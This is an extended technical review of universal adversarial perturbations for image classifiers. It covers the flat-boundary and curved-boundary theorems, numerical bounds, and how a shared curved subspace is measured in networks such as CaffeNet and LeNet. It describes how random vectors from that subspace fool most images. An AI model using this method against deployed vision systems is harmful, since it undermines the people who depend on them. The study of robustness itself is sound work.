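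The group tested the subspace more directly by drawing a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and adding it to images that they had not used to compute those vectors. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of these images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. The test needs new images because singular vectors always fit the columns they come from. If the columns were purely random, the first 100 singular vectors would still capture about seven times as much of those columns as of new ones.

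The group also uses S_f to explain why 500 images were enough to find a universal perturbation for GoogLeNet. If the normals of unseen images lie in the same small subspace, a few hundred examples can reveal much of it.

*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. The matrix columns were perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's error, so they only approximate the normals. The singular values again decayed quickly, and random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled the network on 36% of held-out digits on average. In a network trained on adversarial examples, the decay was slower and the rate was 1.7%. This kind of training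 also moves the boundary further from the images, which may explain part of the lower rate.

### The flat-model theorem

The theorem appeared in the 2017 *Analysis*, and Moosavi Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues published that work in 2018 at the ICLR conference as *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations*. It concerns universal directions, for which either +v or −v has to change the label. Its flat model is the following condition on an image x and a radius ρ:

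if ‖v‖ ≤ ρ and |r(x)·v| ≥ ‖r(x)‖², then x + v or x − v has a different label from x.

The product r(x)·v equals ‖r(x)‖² when v just reaches the tangent plane at the closest boundary point. The condition holds if the original class does not reappear behind that plane within distance ρ. It therefore allows a boundary that bends around the image, which makes the class region smaller, but a boundary that bends away from the image can violate it.

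Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the distance to the boundary to 1 for every image. Let S be a subspace of dimension m such that ‖P r(x)‖ ≥ 1 − ξ for almost all images, where P is the projection onto S. The symbol ξ stood for a norm limit earlier, but here it measures how far the normals stick out of the subspace. Suppose the flat model holds for almost all images up to the radius

ρ = √(em) / ( δ(1 − ξ) )

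where e is 2.718. Then there is a vector v of norm at most ρ such that, for at least a share 1 − δ of the images, +v or −v changes the label.

The proof takes v to be a random vector of length ρ in S. For a fixed image x, the part of r(x) perpendicular to S is also perpendicular to v, so it contributes nothing to r(x)·v, and r(x)·v = P r(x)·v. Under the flat model, the label changes under +v or −v whenever this product is at least 1 in absolute value.

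Now write v as ρu, where u has length 1, and let n be the unit vector along P r(x). The product is ρ‖P r(x)‖(n·u), and the projection has length at least 1 − ξ. It is therefore enough that

|n·u| ≥ 1 / ( ρ(1 − ξ) ) = δ/√(em)

The dot product n·u is the component of a random unit vector along a fixed direction in m dimensions, and its magnitude is typically about 1/√m. By the inequality behind the bounds for semi-random noise, |n·u| is below δ/√(em) with probability at most δ. For any given image, a random v therefore works with probability at least 1 − δ.

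The last step exchanges the average over v with the average over images. For each image, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the possible v are such that v or −v changes its label. The same bound therefore holds on average over all pairs of v and image. So at least one v, the universal direction, changes the labels of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images, with the sign chosen separately for each image.

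Good directions are also common in S. A random vector misses at most a share δ of the images on average, so at most half of the random vectors can miss more than 2δ of them. An attacker who knows S can therefore draw a random vector from it and expect it to work. The normals do not have to be independent or spread evenly within S, because the bound holds for each image separately.

Dohmatob and colleagues object that the theorem requires a subspace aligned with the classifier almost everywhere, and that its conditions are hard to verify in practice because they refer to the closest boundary point. The first requirement is easy to relax. If a share β of the images violates the assumptions, the same averaging still gives a direction that works for at least 1 − δ − β of them. The second objection is more serious in practice, because for a deep network r(x) comes from an approximate search, whereas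 the gradient at the image itself can be computed exactly.

### What the bound gives in numbers

With m = 100, δ = 0.1 and all normals entirely inside the subspace, the bound is √271.8/0.1, or about 165 times the distance to the boundary. It is this large partly because the inequality is loose. In 100 dimensions, the component of a random unit vector along a fixed direction is very nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. Its absolute value exceeds 0.126 standard deviations 90% of the time, so the required norm is about 10/0.126, or 80 times the distance to the boundary.

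The norms of 165 and 80 are not directly comparable with the 393 for random noise, because 393 is the norm at which noise reaches a typical boundary, whereas a 90% success rate also requires v to work for images whose normals are almost perpendicular to it. This requirement introduces the factor 1/δ, which also applies to noise in the full space. By the Gaussian estimate, full-space noise needs a norm of about 3,100 for the same success rate. The shared subspace therefore multiplies the required norm by √(m/d), which is about 1/39 for m = 100.

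The following table repeats this calculation for subspaces of several sizes, so its figures are not measurements. Norms are in multiples of the distance to the boundary. The last column assumes that each image has one flat boundary at distance 1, and gives the share of labels that +v alone would change at norm 39, the length of CaffeNet's universal perturbation.

| Dimension m | Theorem's bound, δ = 0.1 | Gaussian estimate, δ = 0.1 | Labels changed by +v at norm 39 |
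|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 25 | 47% |
| 100 | 165 | 80 | 40% |
| 999 | 521 | 252 | 21% |
| 154,587 (whole space) | about 6,500 | about 3,100 | practically 0% |

The theorem also requires the flat model to hold out to the radius ρ. For CaffeNet, 165 distances are about 8,400 in pixel values, or a sixth of the norm of an average image, so "local" flatness has to extend a long way. Gupta and colleagues tested flatness over large distances in their small digit network by fitting a hyperplane to points on the boundary between each pair of classes. For 38 of the 81 boundaries they fitted, the hyperplane accounted for at least 90% of the variation (a predicted R² of 0.9 or more), so large parts of the boundary were close to flat. In the network trained on adversarial examples, no fit reached that level.

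### Why the theorem gives a direction and not a vector

Near a single flat boundary, x + v crosses if r(x)·v is at least 1, and x − v crosses if it is at most −1. No image can meet both conditions, so the fooling rates of v and −v add up to at most 100%. A random draw is as likely to produce v as −v, so a random vector fools at most half the images on average.

For ordinary universal perturbations, the theorem still implies that if v is a universal direction for a share 1 − δ of the images, then v or −v fools at least half of that share, or 45% of all images when δ = 0.1. No higher guarantee is possible without further assumptions, as the linear classifier with two balanced classes shows.

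An attacker who knows the class of each image can choose the sign accordingly. Dohmatob and colleagues build this choice into their definition of the fooling rate, which counts only inputs on one side of the boundary. Their simplest case is a linear classifier whose boundary has unit normal w. If an attacker may add any vector of length ε from a subspace V, the share of inputs on that side that can cross is

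P( distance to the boundary ≤ ε‖P_V w‖ )

where P_V is the projection onto V. The formula does not assume equal distances. It shows that the fooling rate depends on how many inputs lie close to the boundary as well as on how much of the normal lies in V.

### Several boundaries around one image

A deep network for ImageNet separates 1,000 classes, so an image usually has more than one boundary nearby. Gupta and colleagues note that in a linear classifier, the region with a given label is a convex polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Each face is part of the boundary with one other class. A step along +v can leave the region through one face and a step along −v through another, so both steps can change the label.

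Suppose each image has a second boundary parallel to the first, on the opposite side and twice as far away. At norm 39 and m = 100, a random v then crosses the nearer boundary with probability 40% and the further one with probability 30%. The total of 70% is well above the limit of one half.

In a linear classifier, where the score of class k is w_k·x plus a constant, adding v to any image changes that score by w_k·v. If v is long enough, the classifier assigns every image to the class with the largest w_k·v, and only images that already had that label keep it. These are half of the images if there are two equally common classes, and 0.1% if there are 1,000.

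In a linear classifier, a sufficiently long perturbation has one dominant label. GoogLeNet behaves somewhat like this, but with several dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from one class to another whenever a universal perturbation sent most images of the first class to the second. The arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows within each group pointed to a single class. The procedure for finding the perturbation did not target these dominant labels. The researchers suggest that the labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points. Because there are several, GoogLeNet's response to a long perturbation depends on the starting image in a way that a single set of flat boundaries does not reproduce.

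The linear case also gives an exact value for m. In a linear classifier with L classes, the boundary between classes i and j has the normal w_i − w_j. Every such normal is a combination of the L − 1 differences w_k − w_1, so the normals span at most L − 1 dimensions. The theorem applies with ξ = 0 and m = L − 1, so the norm of the universal perturbation grows as √(L − 1). For 1,000 classes and inputs of CaffeNet's size, that norm is about a twelfth of the norm at which random noise reaches the same success rate.

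Gupta and colleagues tested how well this linear account applies to real networks. They removed the activation functions from a trained network and replaced its max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging. This left a linear classifier with one weight vector per class. For each class, they built a perturbation that points from that class's weight vector towards the average of all the others, and applied it to the original network. Limited to a change of 10 out of 255 per colour value, these perturbations fooled five ImageNet networks on 34% to 51% of images. Each perturbation is universal only within its class.

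Intermediate versions of the attack on VGG-16 show where linear approximation fails. An attack that linearised the network separately around each image and aimed at the nearest class fooled 99.4% of images. Aiming at the average of the other classes instead reduced the rate only to 96.2%, so the exact choice of boundary matters little. Replacing the separate linearisations with one linear network for all images reduced the rate to 46.0%. The normals near different images evidently have much in common, but they differ too much for one linear classifier to approximate the network well.

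### How well the flat model fits CaffeNet

For CaffeNet, the flat model predicts that a random vector of norm 39 from a shared 100-dimensional subspace changes 40% of labels, close to the measured 38%. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the prediction changes little when the assumptions change. If only half the length of each normal lay in the subspace, the predicted rate would still be 30%. Additional nearby boundaries would raise that rate, so the model could overestimate how much of each normal lies in the subspace, underestimate the number of boundaries, and still match the measurement.

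The model's predictions are much less accurate for random noise. At norm 39, the noise would have to deviate by ten standard deviations to cross a boundary at distance 1, so the predicted fooling rate is practically zero. The measured rate was 10%.

The most likely reason is that the distances vary widely. If each image has a single flat boundary, a rate of 10% requires at least one image in six to lie within a fifth of the typical distance. The classifier would give two classes nearly equal scores on these images. They also contribute to the 38%, since almost any vector from the normal subspace has about an even chance of fooling the classifier on them.

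The universal perturbation's 85.6% fooling rate at the same norm is harder to explain. In the 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the gap to the search procedure, which picks a direction that fools as many images as possible instead of a random vector from the subspace. In his thesis, Moosavi-Dezfooli repeated the measurement but concluded from the gap that the flat model does not fully account for the vulnerability.

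The gap alone is not enough to decide between these readings. Even with one flat boundary per image, a specific vector v could fool well over half the images if the normals leaned slightly towards it on average. For example, if the cosines of the angles between the normals and v averaged 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a v of norm 39 would fool about 86% of images at distance 1. Such a lean cannot be detected from the singular values of N, because negating any column leaves them unchanged.

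There is some evidence that the normals do not lean towards a common direction. If they did, the sum of the minimal perturbations over thousands of images would point roughly along that direction and should itself be a good universal perturbation. On CaffeNet, this sum did far worse than the universal perturbation. The test is not conclusive, because the sum gives more weight to images far from the boundary, but it makes it less likely that flat boundaries whose normals simply lean one way explain the 85.6% fooling rate.

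The 2017 *Analysis* by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. It describes the theorem as a partial explanation for deep networks, because their normals approximately span a subspace that typically has more dimensions than there are classes. With 1,000 classes, m would be at least 1,000. The theorem's bound would exceed 520 distances for a 90% success rate, and even the Gaussian estimate would be about 250, more than six times the norm of the actual perturbation. The first 100 singular vectors would contain only part of the typical normal, which would also fit a plot of singular values that ends at 5.

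These bounds are upper limits, so when they are large, flat boundaries with shared normals do not guarantee a short universal perturbation, though one may still exist. The group therefore turned to the directions in which the boundary curves. On a small network, random vectors from a subspace of such directions fooled more images than random vectors from S_f.

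## Boundaries that curve in shared directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues based their second theorem on decision boundaries that bend around the images, so that even a step at right angles to the normal reaches a boundary. The theorem assumes that the images share a subspace of directions in which the boundaries bend this way, but it does not restrict the directions of the normals.

### The boundary as a circle

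Consider the plane that contains the image x, its minimal perturbation r and one other direction. Put x at the origin and let r point up with length 1. The simplest curved boundary in this plane consists of the points v for which

κ‖v − r‖² + r·(v − r) = 0

Without the first term, this is the equation of the tangent line at height 1. The first term bends the line down around x. If v goes s to the side and h up, the equation becomes

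κ(s² + (h − 1)²) + (h − 1) = 0

and completing the square gives

s² + (h − 1 + 1/(2κ))² = 1/(4κ²)

This is a circle of radius 1/(2κ). The tip of r is its highest point, and its center lies directly below that point. For κ = 0.01 the radius is 50, so x is 1 below the top of the circle and 99 above the bottom.

A step straight to the side has h = 0 and meets the circle at

s = √(1/κ − 1)

which is 9.95 for κ = 0.01. The distance is the same to the left and to the right.

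Most directions lean a little towards the boundary or away from it. If a unit vector v has component c along r, a step of length t along v meets the circle when

κt² + (1 − 2κ)ct − (1 − κ) = 0

This equation has one positive and one negative root, whose absolute values are the distances to the circle along v and −v. The product of the two distances is 1/κ − 1, whatever the tilt. For κ = 0.01 and c = 0.2, a step along v leaves the circle after 4.2 and a step along −v after 23.8. If the boundary were flat, a step along v would reach it after 5 and a step along −v would never reach it, so curvature allows a perturbation with the wrong sign to cross the boundary, though it must be longer.

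The circle's curvature is 2κ, so the theorem's κ is half the usual curvature of a normal section. For example, a normal-section curvature of 0.02 corresponds to κ = 0.01 in the theorem. The factor of two arises because the theorem's quadratic omits the ½ that precedes the Hessian term in the standard second-order expansion. A figure caption in the 2017 *Analysis* gives the radius as 1/κ, which would be correct with the ½ but does not match the formula as printed.

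### The upper limit on curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute vulnerability to universal perturbations to the large curvature of the decision boundary, and their bound shrinks as κ grows. However, κ is measured in units of the distance to the boundary, and in those units it has an upper limit.

The lowest point of the circle is 1/κ − 1 below x. At κ = 1 this distance is zero, so x would lie on the boundary. For larger κ, x would lie outside the circle, where the model assigns a different label from x's. So κ has to be below 1.

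The upper limit is lower still because r is the shortest way to the boundary. The bottom of the circle must be at least as far from x as the top is, so 1/κ − 1 ≥ 1 and κ ≤ ½. At κ = ½, x is at the center, and a step of length 1 reaches the circle in every direction.

The formula for the bound still gives values past this point, but no classifier can meet the theorem's assumptions there. With κ = 4 and a very large subspace, for example, the formula gives a norm close to ½, which is shorter than the minimal perturbation of any image. The values of κ that matter for universal perturbations are far below the ceiling in any case.

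### The theorem

As in the flat model, every image lies at distance 1 from the boundary. Let H be the Hessian of F at the contact point x + r, where F is again the score of the rival class minus the score of the image's own class, and let α be the length of F's gradient there. The curved model is the following condition on an image x and a radius ρ:

if ‖v‖ ≤ ρ and (v − r)ᵀH(v − r) + α r·(v − r) ≥ 0, then x + v has a different label from x.

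The 2017 preprint prints the inequality with ≤ 0, which cannot be right. For v = 0 and a flat boundary, the left-hand side is −α, which is negative, so the printed condition would require x to have a different label from itself. The preprint's proof uses ≥ 0, as does the condition above.

The theorem also needs a subspace S of dimension m, the same for all images. A direction v in S qualifies for an image x if

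uᵀHu ≥ κα‖u‖² for every vector u in the plane spanned by r and v.

This means the boundary in that plane curves around x at least as strongly as the circle does. For almost every image, a random direction in S must meet this condition with probability at least 1 − β, so up to a fraction β of the directions in S may fail, and these may differ between images.

Suppose these assumptions hold with

ρ = (1/κ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ

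Then there is a vector v of norm at most ρ that changes the labels of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of the images. This v is a universal perturbation with a single sign, whereas the flat theorem provides only a universal direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stress that the curved theorem does not generalise the flat one. The curved bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero, instead of approaching the flat bound.

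The qualifying condition covers every u in the plane, including r itself. Along r, it limits how fast the slope of F changes across the boundary, which doesn't affect how the boundary bends at the contact point. If the condition fails along r for an image, no v in S qualifies for that image, because every plane contains r. Including r probably makes the condition stricter than necessary. If the second derivative along r were zero and there were no mixed terms, the circle would become the parabola h = 1 − κs². For κ = 0.01, a sideways step would meet the parabola at a distance of 10, compared with 9.95 for the circle.

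### Why the bound holds

The proof begins, like that of the flat theorem, with a fixed image x and a random unit vector v from S. With probability at least 1 − β, v qualifies. In that case the quadratic expression at ρv is at least α times

κ‖ρv − r‖² + r·(ρv − r)

so the label changes whenever this simpler expression is at least zero, which means whenever ρv lies on or outside the circle. An unknown boundary has thus given way to a known circle that encloses it. Because v and r both have length 1, the expression expands to

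κρ² + κ − 1 + ρ(1 − 2κ)(r·v)

The term κρ² is the gain from curvature, and −1 is the distance to make up. Only the last term depends on the random draw. It helps if v leans towards the tangent plane and hurts if it leans away.

A random v rarely leans far. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost all the surface lies near any given equator, a fact known as concentration of measure. In the form that the proof uses,

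P( |r·v| ≥ a ) ≤ 2 exp(−ma²/2)

Setting a = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) makes the right-hand side equal to δ. For m = 100 and δ = 0.1, a is 0.245. The inequality holds for every direction of r. If only part of r lies in S, r·v is even smaller.

With probability at least 1 − δ − β, then, v qualifies and leans by at most a. Since 1 − 2κ lies between 0 and 1, the last term is at least −aρ, and the label changes if

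κρ² − aρ − 1 ≥ 0

The larger root of this quadratic is (a + √(a² + 4κ))/(2κ). Since √(a² + 4κ) ≤ a + 2√κ, this root is at most a/κ + 1/√κ, the norm in the theorem.

Therefore, for each image, at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of the vectors work. Swapping the averages over vectors and images, as in the flat theorem, shows that some vector works for at least that fraction of the images.

The argument also implies that random vectors from S are universal perturbations, with an average fooling rate of at least 1 − δ − β, so finding one requires no search once S is known. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues emphasise this prediction and test it on trained networks.

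The inequality limits the lean in both directions, and the qualifying condition is the same for v and −v. It follows, though they do not say so, that both vectors change the label of a given image with probability at least 1 − δ − β. With δ + β = 0.2, the fooling rates of v and −v add up to at least 160% on average, compared with at most 100% for single flat boundaries. A low rate for −v would therefore count against the curved model, but high rates for both signs would not prove curvature, since several flat boundaries around an image can also produce them.

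### What the bound gives in numbers

The table gives norms in multiples of the distance to the boundary, for m = 100, δ = 0.1 and β = 0. The Gaussian estimate uses the actual distribution of r·v instead of the concentration inequality, assuming the normals lie entirely in S. The last column is for normals perpendicular to S, so every step is purely sideways. All the figures are calculated, and none uses a measured curvature.

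| κ | Theorem's bound | Gaussian estimate | Normals perpendicular to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 276 | 135 | 32 |

CaffeNet's universal perturbation has norm 39, and the flat theorem's bound for the same m and δ is 165. The curved theorem's bound shrinks as κ increases, dropping below 165 at a κ of about 0.0017 and below 39 at about 0.0087. At κ = 0.1, the curved theorem would guarantee a perturbation one-seventh as long as the one the search procedure found.

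These thresholds depend heavily on the directions of the normals. By the Gaussian estimate, κ = 0.0039 is enough for a norm of 39. If the normals are perpendicular to S, 0.00066 is enough, a thirteenth of what the theorem requires. Anyone judging whether a measured curvature is large enough to explain the universal perturbation therefore needs to know how much of the normals lies in S.

In the flat model, the components of the normals in S make a universal direction possible. In the curved model, they weaken the guarantee, because about half of the random vectors lean away from any given boundary and must still be long enough to reach it. As a result, the flat bound grows as √m, while the curved bound shrinks because a larger m reduces the lean. For κ = 0.01, the norm falls from 87 at m = 10 to 34 at m = 100 and 18 at m = 1,000. A larger subspace is an advantage only if the boundary curves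 around most images in most of the subspace's directions.

The assumption of equal distances also matters less for a curved boundary than for a flat one. If an image is a distance R from a boundary that follows a circle of radius q, a sideways step crosses the boundary after a length of √(2qR − R²). When q is much larger than R, an image four times as far away needs a step about twice as long, compared with four times as long for a flat boundary. For CaffeNet, with a typical distance to the boundary of 51 in pixel values, κ = 0.01 corresponds to a radius of about 2,550, or a twentieth of the norm of an average image.

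### Curving around images on both sides

The theorem requires the boundary to curve around almost all images, including images of both classes that it separates. This can happen if different images are near different parts of the boundary, because each part can then have the same sign of curvature relative to its own image. It can't happen for two images directly opposite each other, just as a wall that curves around a person on one side curves away from a person directly opposite. In his thesis, Moosavi Dezfooli considers the same difficulty for negative curvature and argues that natural images are so sparse in the input space that no two lie exactly opposite each other.

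The answer works equally well for positive curvature. If the boundary is a wavy horizontal line, with the images of the lower class under its crests and those of the upper class above its troughs, it curves around every image. A single horizontal step of about half a wavelength, in either direction, then moves every image into the other class, which no single vector could do with a flat boundary.

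The images have to share the horizontal direction. If the boundary curved in a different random set of directions near each image, a direction in which it curved for one image would be like random noise for another.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Near natural images, the boundaries Moosavi Dezfooli measured are almost flat in most directions and curve significantly in only a few. He uses this to explain what he calls a "seeming paradox", that the random slices are nearly straight even though the theory needs curved boundaries.

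A simplified network shows why the few curved directions are hard to notice. Suppose that its boundary curves with κ = 0.01 in a subspace S of 100 dimensions and is flat in all the others, with CaffeNet's input size of d = 154,587. A random vector of length t has only about m/d of its squared length in S, so the bending brings the boundary closer by

κt² · m/d

At t = 39 this is about 0.01, or 1% of the distance to the boundary. A vector of the same length inside S brings the boundary closer by κt² = 15, or fifteen times that distance.

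Random slices would not reveal such a subspace. The curvature in a slice along a random direction would average about 0.000013, a tenth of the limit that the VGG-F slices stayed within in the 2016 tests. At 100 distances to the side, about as far as those slices extend, the boundary would have moved by less than 0.07 distances.

The bending also has too little effect to disturb the measured agreement with the semi-random √(d/m) law. In a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation of norm about 10. Even if the attacker chose the vector in this subspace most closely aligned with S, the bending would contribute less than 2% of the distance.

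The curved directions can matter for pure random noise, which has to be about √d long to change the label. At that length the formula gives κm, which is 1 in this example, so the curved directions alone would bring the boundary all the way to the image. The median norm of random noise that changes a label, with either sign allowed, would fall from about 580 to about 280. The √d law would still be correct as an order of magnitude, but the curved directions are negligible for noise of this length only if κm is well below 1.

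Both phenomena can therefore occur in one network, although the two theorems cannot both guarantee them at comparable settings. The 2016 theorem on random noise measures curvature with the largest balls that fit inside the class regions. At κ = 0.01, the curved theorem confines the region around x to a disc of radius 50 in each qualifying plane, so a ball inside that region that touches the boundary at the contact point can have a radius of at most 50. The inscribed-ball curvature is then at least 0.02. For a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the random-noise theorem requires a curvature of at most 0.0018. A curvature of 0.02 meets its condition only if the subspace has more than a tenth of the dimensions.

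Under the limit of 0.0018, κ could be at most 0.0009, and the curved theorem's bound would be about 305 for m = 100 and δ = 0.1. But both sets of conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With κ = 0.0009 and normals perpendicular to S, a sideways step reaches the boundary after 33 distances, less than the length of CaffeNet's universal perturbation. A boundary could therefore, in principle, stay within the strict curvature limit and still allow a universal perturbation as short as the observed one.

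The clash arises because the inscribed-ball measure is strict. The weaker flatness condition of Franceschi and colleagues allows such a curved subspace as long as κm is small.

### Curvature and the linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an older, contrasting explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear score w·x changes by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights if each pixel changes by at most ε. With many pixels, imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Moosavi Dezfooli recounts that the success of the fast gradient sign method was part of the argument for this hypothesis, because the method is exact for linear classifiers.

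Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that vulnerability to universal perturbations comes from large curvature of the decision boundary. They present this as a reversal of earlier explanations, which pointed to high linearity, low flexibility and flat decision boundaries. Two of those explanations came from papers by members of the group. They describe their bound as the first formal result to tie robustness closely to large curvature.

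The two accounts conflict less than this contrast suggests, because they explain different things. The curved theorem measures every length in units of the distance to the boundary, so it takes that distance as given. It specifies how much longer a universal perturbation has to be than a minimal one, but it doesn't explain why minimal perturbations are so short. The linearity hypothesis addresses that question. A network could have short minimal perturbations because its scores are nearly linear close to each image, and universal perturbations because its boundary bends farther out.

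The accounts also concern different objects, since a network with a flat boundary can still have highly nonlinear scores. Moosavi Dezfooli also cites work that directly challenges the linearity hypothesis, including Tanay and Griffin (2016). *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* proposes that adversarial examples arise when the boundary is tilted relative to the data.

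Universality does not require curvature either, as the flat theorem's result for linear classifiers shows. For CaffeNet, the flat theorem does not guarantee a perturbation as short as the one observed. The curved theorem could reach the observed norm if trained networks have a shared subspace with a κ of roughly 0.001 to 0.01, depending on their normals.

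## Measuring the curved subspace in trained networks

The curved theorem applies to a trained network only if the network has a subspace in which the boundary bends around most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for one in their 2017 *Analysis*, estimating it from 100 images and testing it on held-out images. Their main experiments used LeNet, trained on the 3,072-dimensional images of CIFAR-10.

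### Building the subspace

The construction of the curved subspace S_c takes five steps.

1. For each image x, find the minimal perturbation r(x) and take the point z = x + r(x), where it meets the boundary.
2. Compute the Hessian H of the score difference F at z.
3. Project H onto the plane tangent to the boundary. If n is the unit normal at z, the projection is P = I − nnᵀ and the projected Hessian is PHP.
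4. Average the projected Hessians over the images to get a single matrix H̄.
5. Find the m eigenvectors of H̄ with the largest eigenvalues. Their span is S_c.

The third step projects the Hessian H onto the boundary's tangent plane because a score can change nonlinearly along the normal even when the boundary is flat. For example, if t is the height above a flat boundary, the function F = t + t² is zero everywhere on the boundary but has a non-zero Hessian. The projection removes this part of H and leaves only the part due to the boundary's curvature.

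The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the unit vector v that maximizes vᵀH̄v. It is the direction in which F curves upward most strongly along the boundaries, on average over the images. Each later eigenvector maximizes the same quantity among unit vectors perpendicular to the earlier ones.

Averaging favours directions that the images share. Suppose each of 100 boundaries bends equally strongly in one direction. H̄ has one large eigenvalue if all 100 directions coincide, but 100 eigenvalues, each a hundredth as large, if they are mutually perpendicular.

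For CaffeNet, H̄ would have about 24 billion entries. Storing it is unnecessary, because standard methods for finding leading eigenvectors need only its products with vectors. Such a product follows from the change in the gradient over a short step h:

Hv ≈ ( ∇F(z + hv) − ∇F(z − hv) ) / 2h

This takes two ordinary gradient computations per image. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) computed their averaged Hessians from such gradient differences in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*.

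### Curvature of a boundary made of flat pieces

In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), F is piecewise linear, so their boundaries have creases. The Hessian is zero inside each piece and does not exist on the crease between two pieces. Jetley and colleagues describe the curvature of such a boundary as "either zero or undefined" everywhere.

The boundary bends only at the creases between its flat pieces, so *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) defines the boundary's curvature as the angle between neighbouring pieces. This angle depends on how the pieces are tilted, not on where they lie.

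Someone walking around a room with 100 equal straight walls turns 3.6 degrees at each corner and 360 degrees in all, which is about as much turning per metre as in a round room of the same size. The gradient difference measures this kind of turning as long as the step h spans many creases. If h is so short that it spans at most one, the formula gives zero unless the step crosses a crease, in which case the result doubles each time h is halved.

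The measured value is therefore the curvature of a smoothed version of the boundary, and it depends on how coarse the smoothing is. Curvatures computed with the same step in the same network can still be used to rank directions and to tell positive from negative curvature, but their absolute size is less meaningful.

The relevant scale for universal perturbations is coarse, because the theorem requires the class region to fit inside a disc out to the full length of the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is a more global condition than the usual curvature at the contact point.

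### The distribution of principal curvatures

The principal curvatures at a boundary point are the eigenvalues of PHP divided by the length of the gradient. A CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 of them at each point. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) showed that the largest principal curvature can grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights, so a boundary can bend strongly in some direction without any training.

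*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) measured all the principal curvatures of the decision boundary in two trained networks, LeNet and NiN, at points near 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images. In the average profile, the large majority of the curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones outweighed the positive ones, so on average the boundary bends away from the images.

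This is consistent with the curved theorem, because the average curvature over 3,071 directions can be negative even when the curvature along a hundred of them is strongly positive. But it means that positive curvature is not typical of the boundary as a whole.

The 2017 preprint of the same study is inconsistent about the sign of the curvature. Fawzi and colleagues found that the average curvature had the same sign near 97% of natural images for LeNet and 94% for NiN. The preprint's text gives that sign as negative, but its table labels give it as positive. The text is probably right, because the preprint's test for altered images accepts an image as natural if the average is below zero. The test defines F as the rival score minus the image's own score, so a negative value means that the boundary bends away from the image.

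For images with a minimal perturbation, the sign reversed in 96% of cases for LeNet and 93% for NiN. This adds little independent evidence, because a minimal perturbation moves the image just past the boundary, so the perturbed image lies near the same part of the boundary, on the other side.

The group also applied the test to three ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-19. On GoogLeNet, with the best threshold, the test distinguished natural images from minimally perturbed ones with more than 95% accuracy. It was less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times the minimal length. To save computation, the group estimated the average curvature at the image rather than at the boundary, so the results are indirect evidence that the bias towards negative curvature extends to larger networks.

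### Do images share the curved directions?

To test whether boundary points near different images share curved directions, Fawzi and colleagues computed the most curved principal directions at boundary points near 100 training images and collected them in one matrix. They took the matrix's leading singular vectors as candidate shared directions. At 1,000 boundary points near unseen images, they then divided the magnitude of the curvature along each candidate by the average magnitude along random directions.

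The ratio was well above 1 for the leading candidates, so the boundary also curves along these directions near images other than the 100 used to find them. Because the ratio compares absolute values, it does not distinguish a boundary that bends around the image from one that bends away. The leading directions look like small patches of parallel stripes, similar to the edge detectors used in image processing.

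The first 200 of these directions span a subspace S. LeNet misclassified far more images under noise confined to S than under noise of the same size perpendicular to S. The group also measured the fraction of various vectors' length that lies in S. For random vectors, the expected fraction is √(200/3,072), or about 0.25.

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimal perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
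| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gradient of the image itself | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The gradient in the last row describes how brightness changes across the picture, so adding a small multiple of it shifts the picture slightly. Differences between images lie in S less than chance would predict, so the directions in which the boundary bends are not the main directions in which photographs differ.

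The second row makes the noise experiment harder to interpret. Minimal perturbations are the boundary's normals, so S contains a large part of the normals as well as the curved directions. A random unit vector in S typically has a component of 0.64/√200, or about 0.045, along a given LeNet normal, compared with about 0.014 for one perpendicular to S. Noise in S would therefore be about three times as effective as noise outside it even if every boundary were flat. The experiment shows that S is sensitive, but does not separate the effect of curvature from that of shared normals.

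### Random vectors from the curved subspace

The 2017 *Analysis* tests the positively curved directions specifically. For 1,000 validation images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the curvature of LeNet's boundary over random directions in S_c. The average was strongly positive when m was small, although they had built S_c from only 100 other images.

This supports the theorem's assumption but does not fully establish it. The theorem requires most directions in the subspace to be curved for almost every image, whereas the experiment reports averages and their spread. The theorem's condition also covers the normal direction, which the projection removes. The formula for the plotted quantity does not divide by the gradient's length, so its values have the right sign but are not in the units of κ.

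To test the prediction that random vectors from S_c are universal perturbations, the group drew such vectors and scaled them to one fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool most images. With a small m, these vectors fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of the validation images. The iterative algorithm from the 2016 paper achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Using fewer images to compute S_c is a smaller advantage than it seems, because each image contributes a whole matrix of second derivatives.

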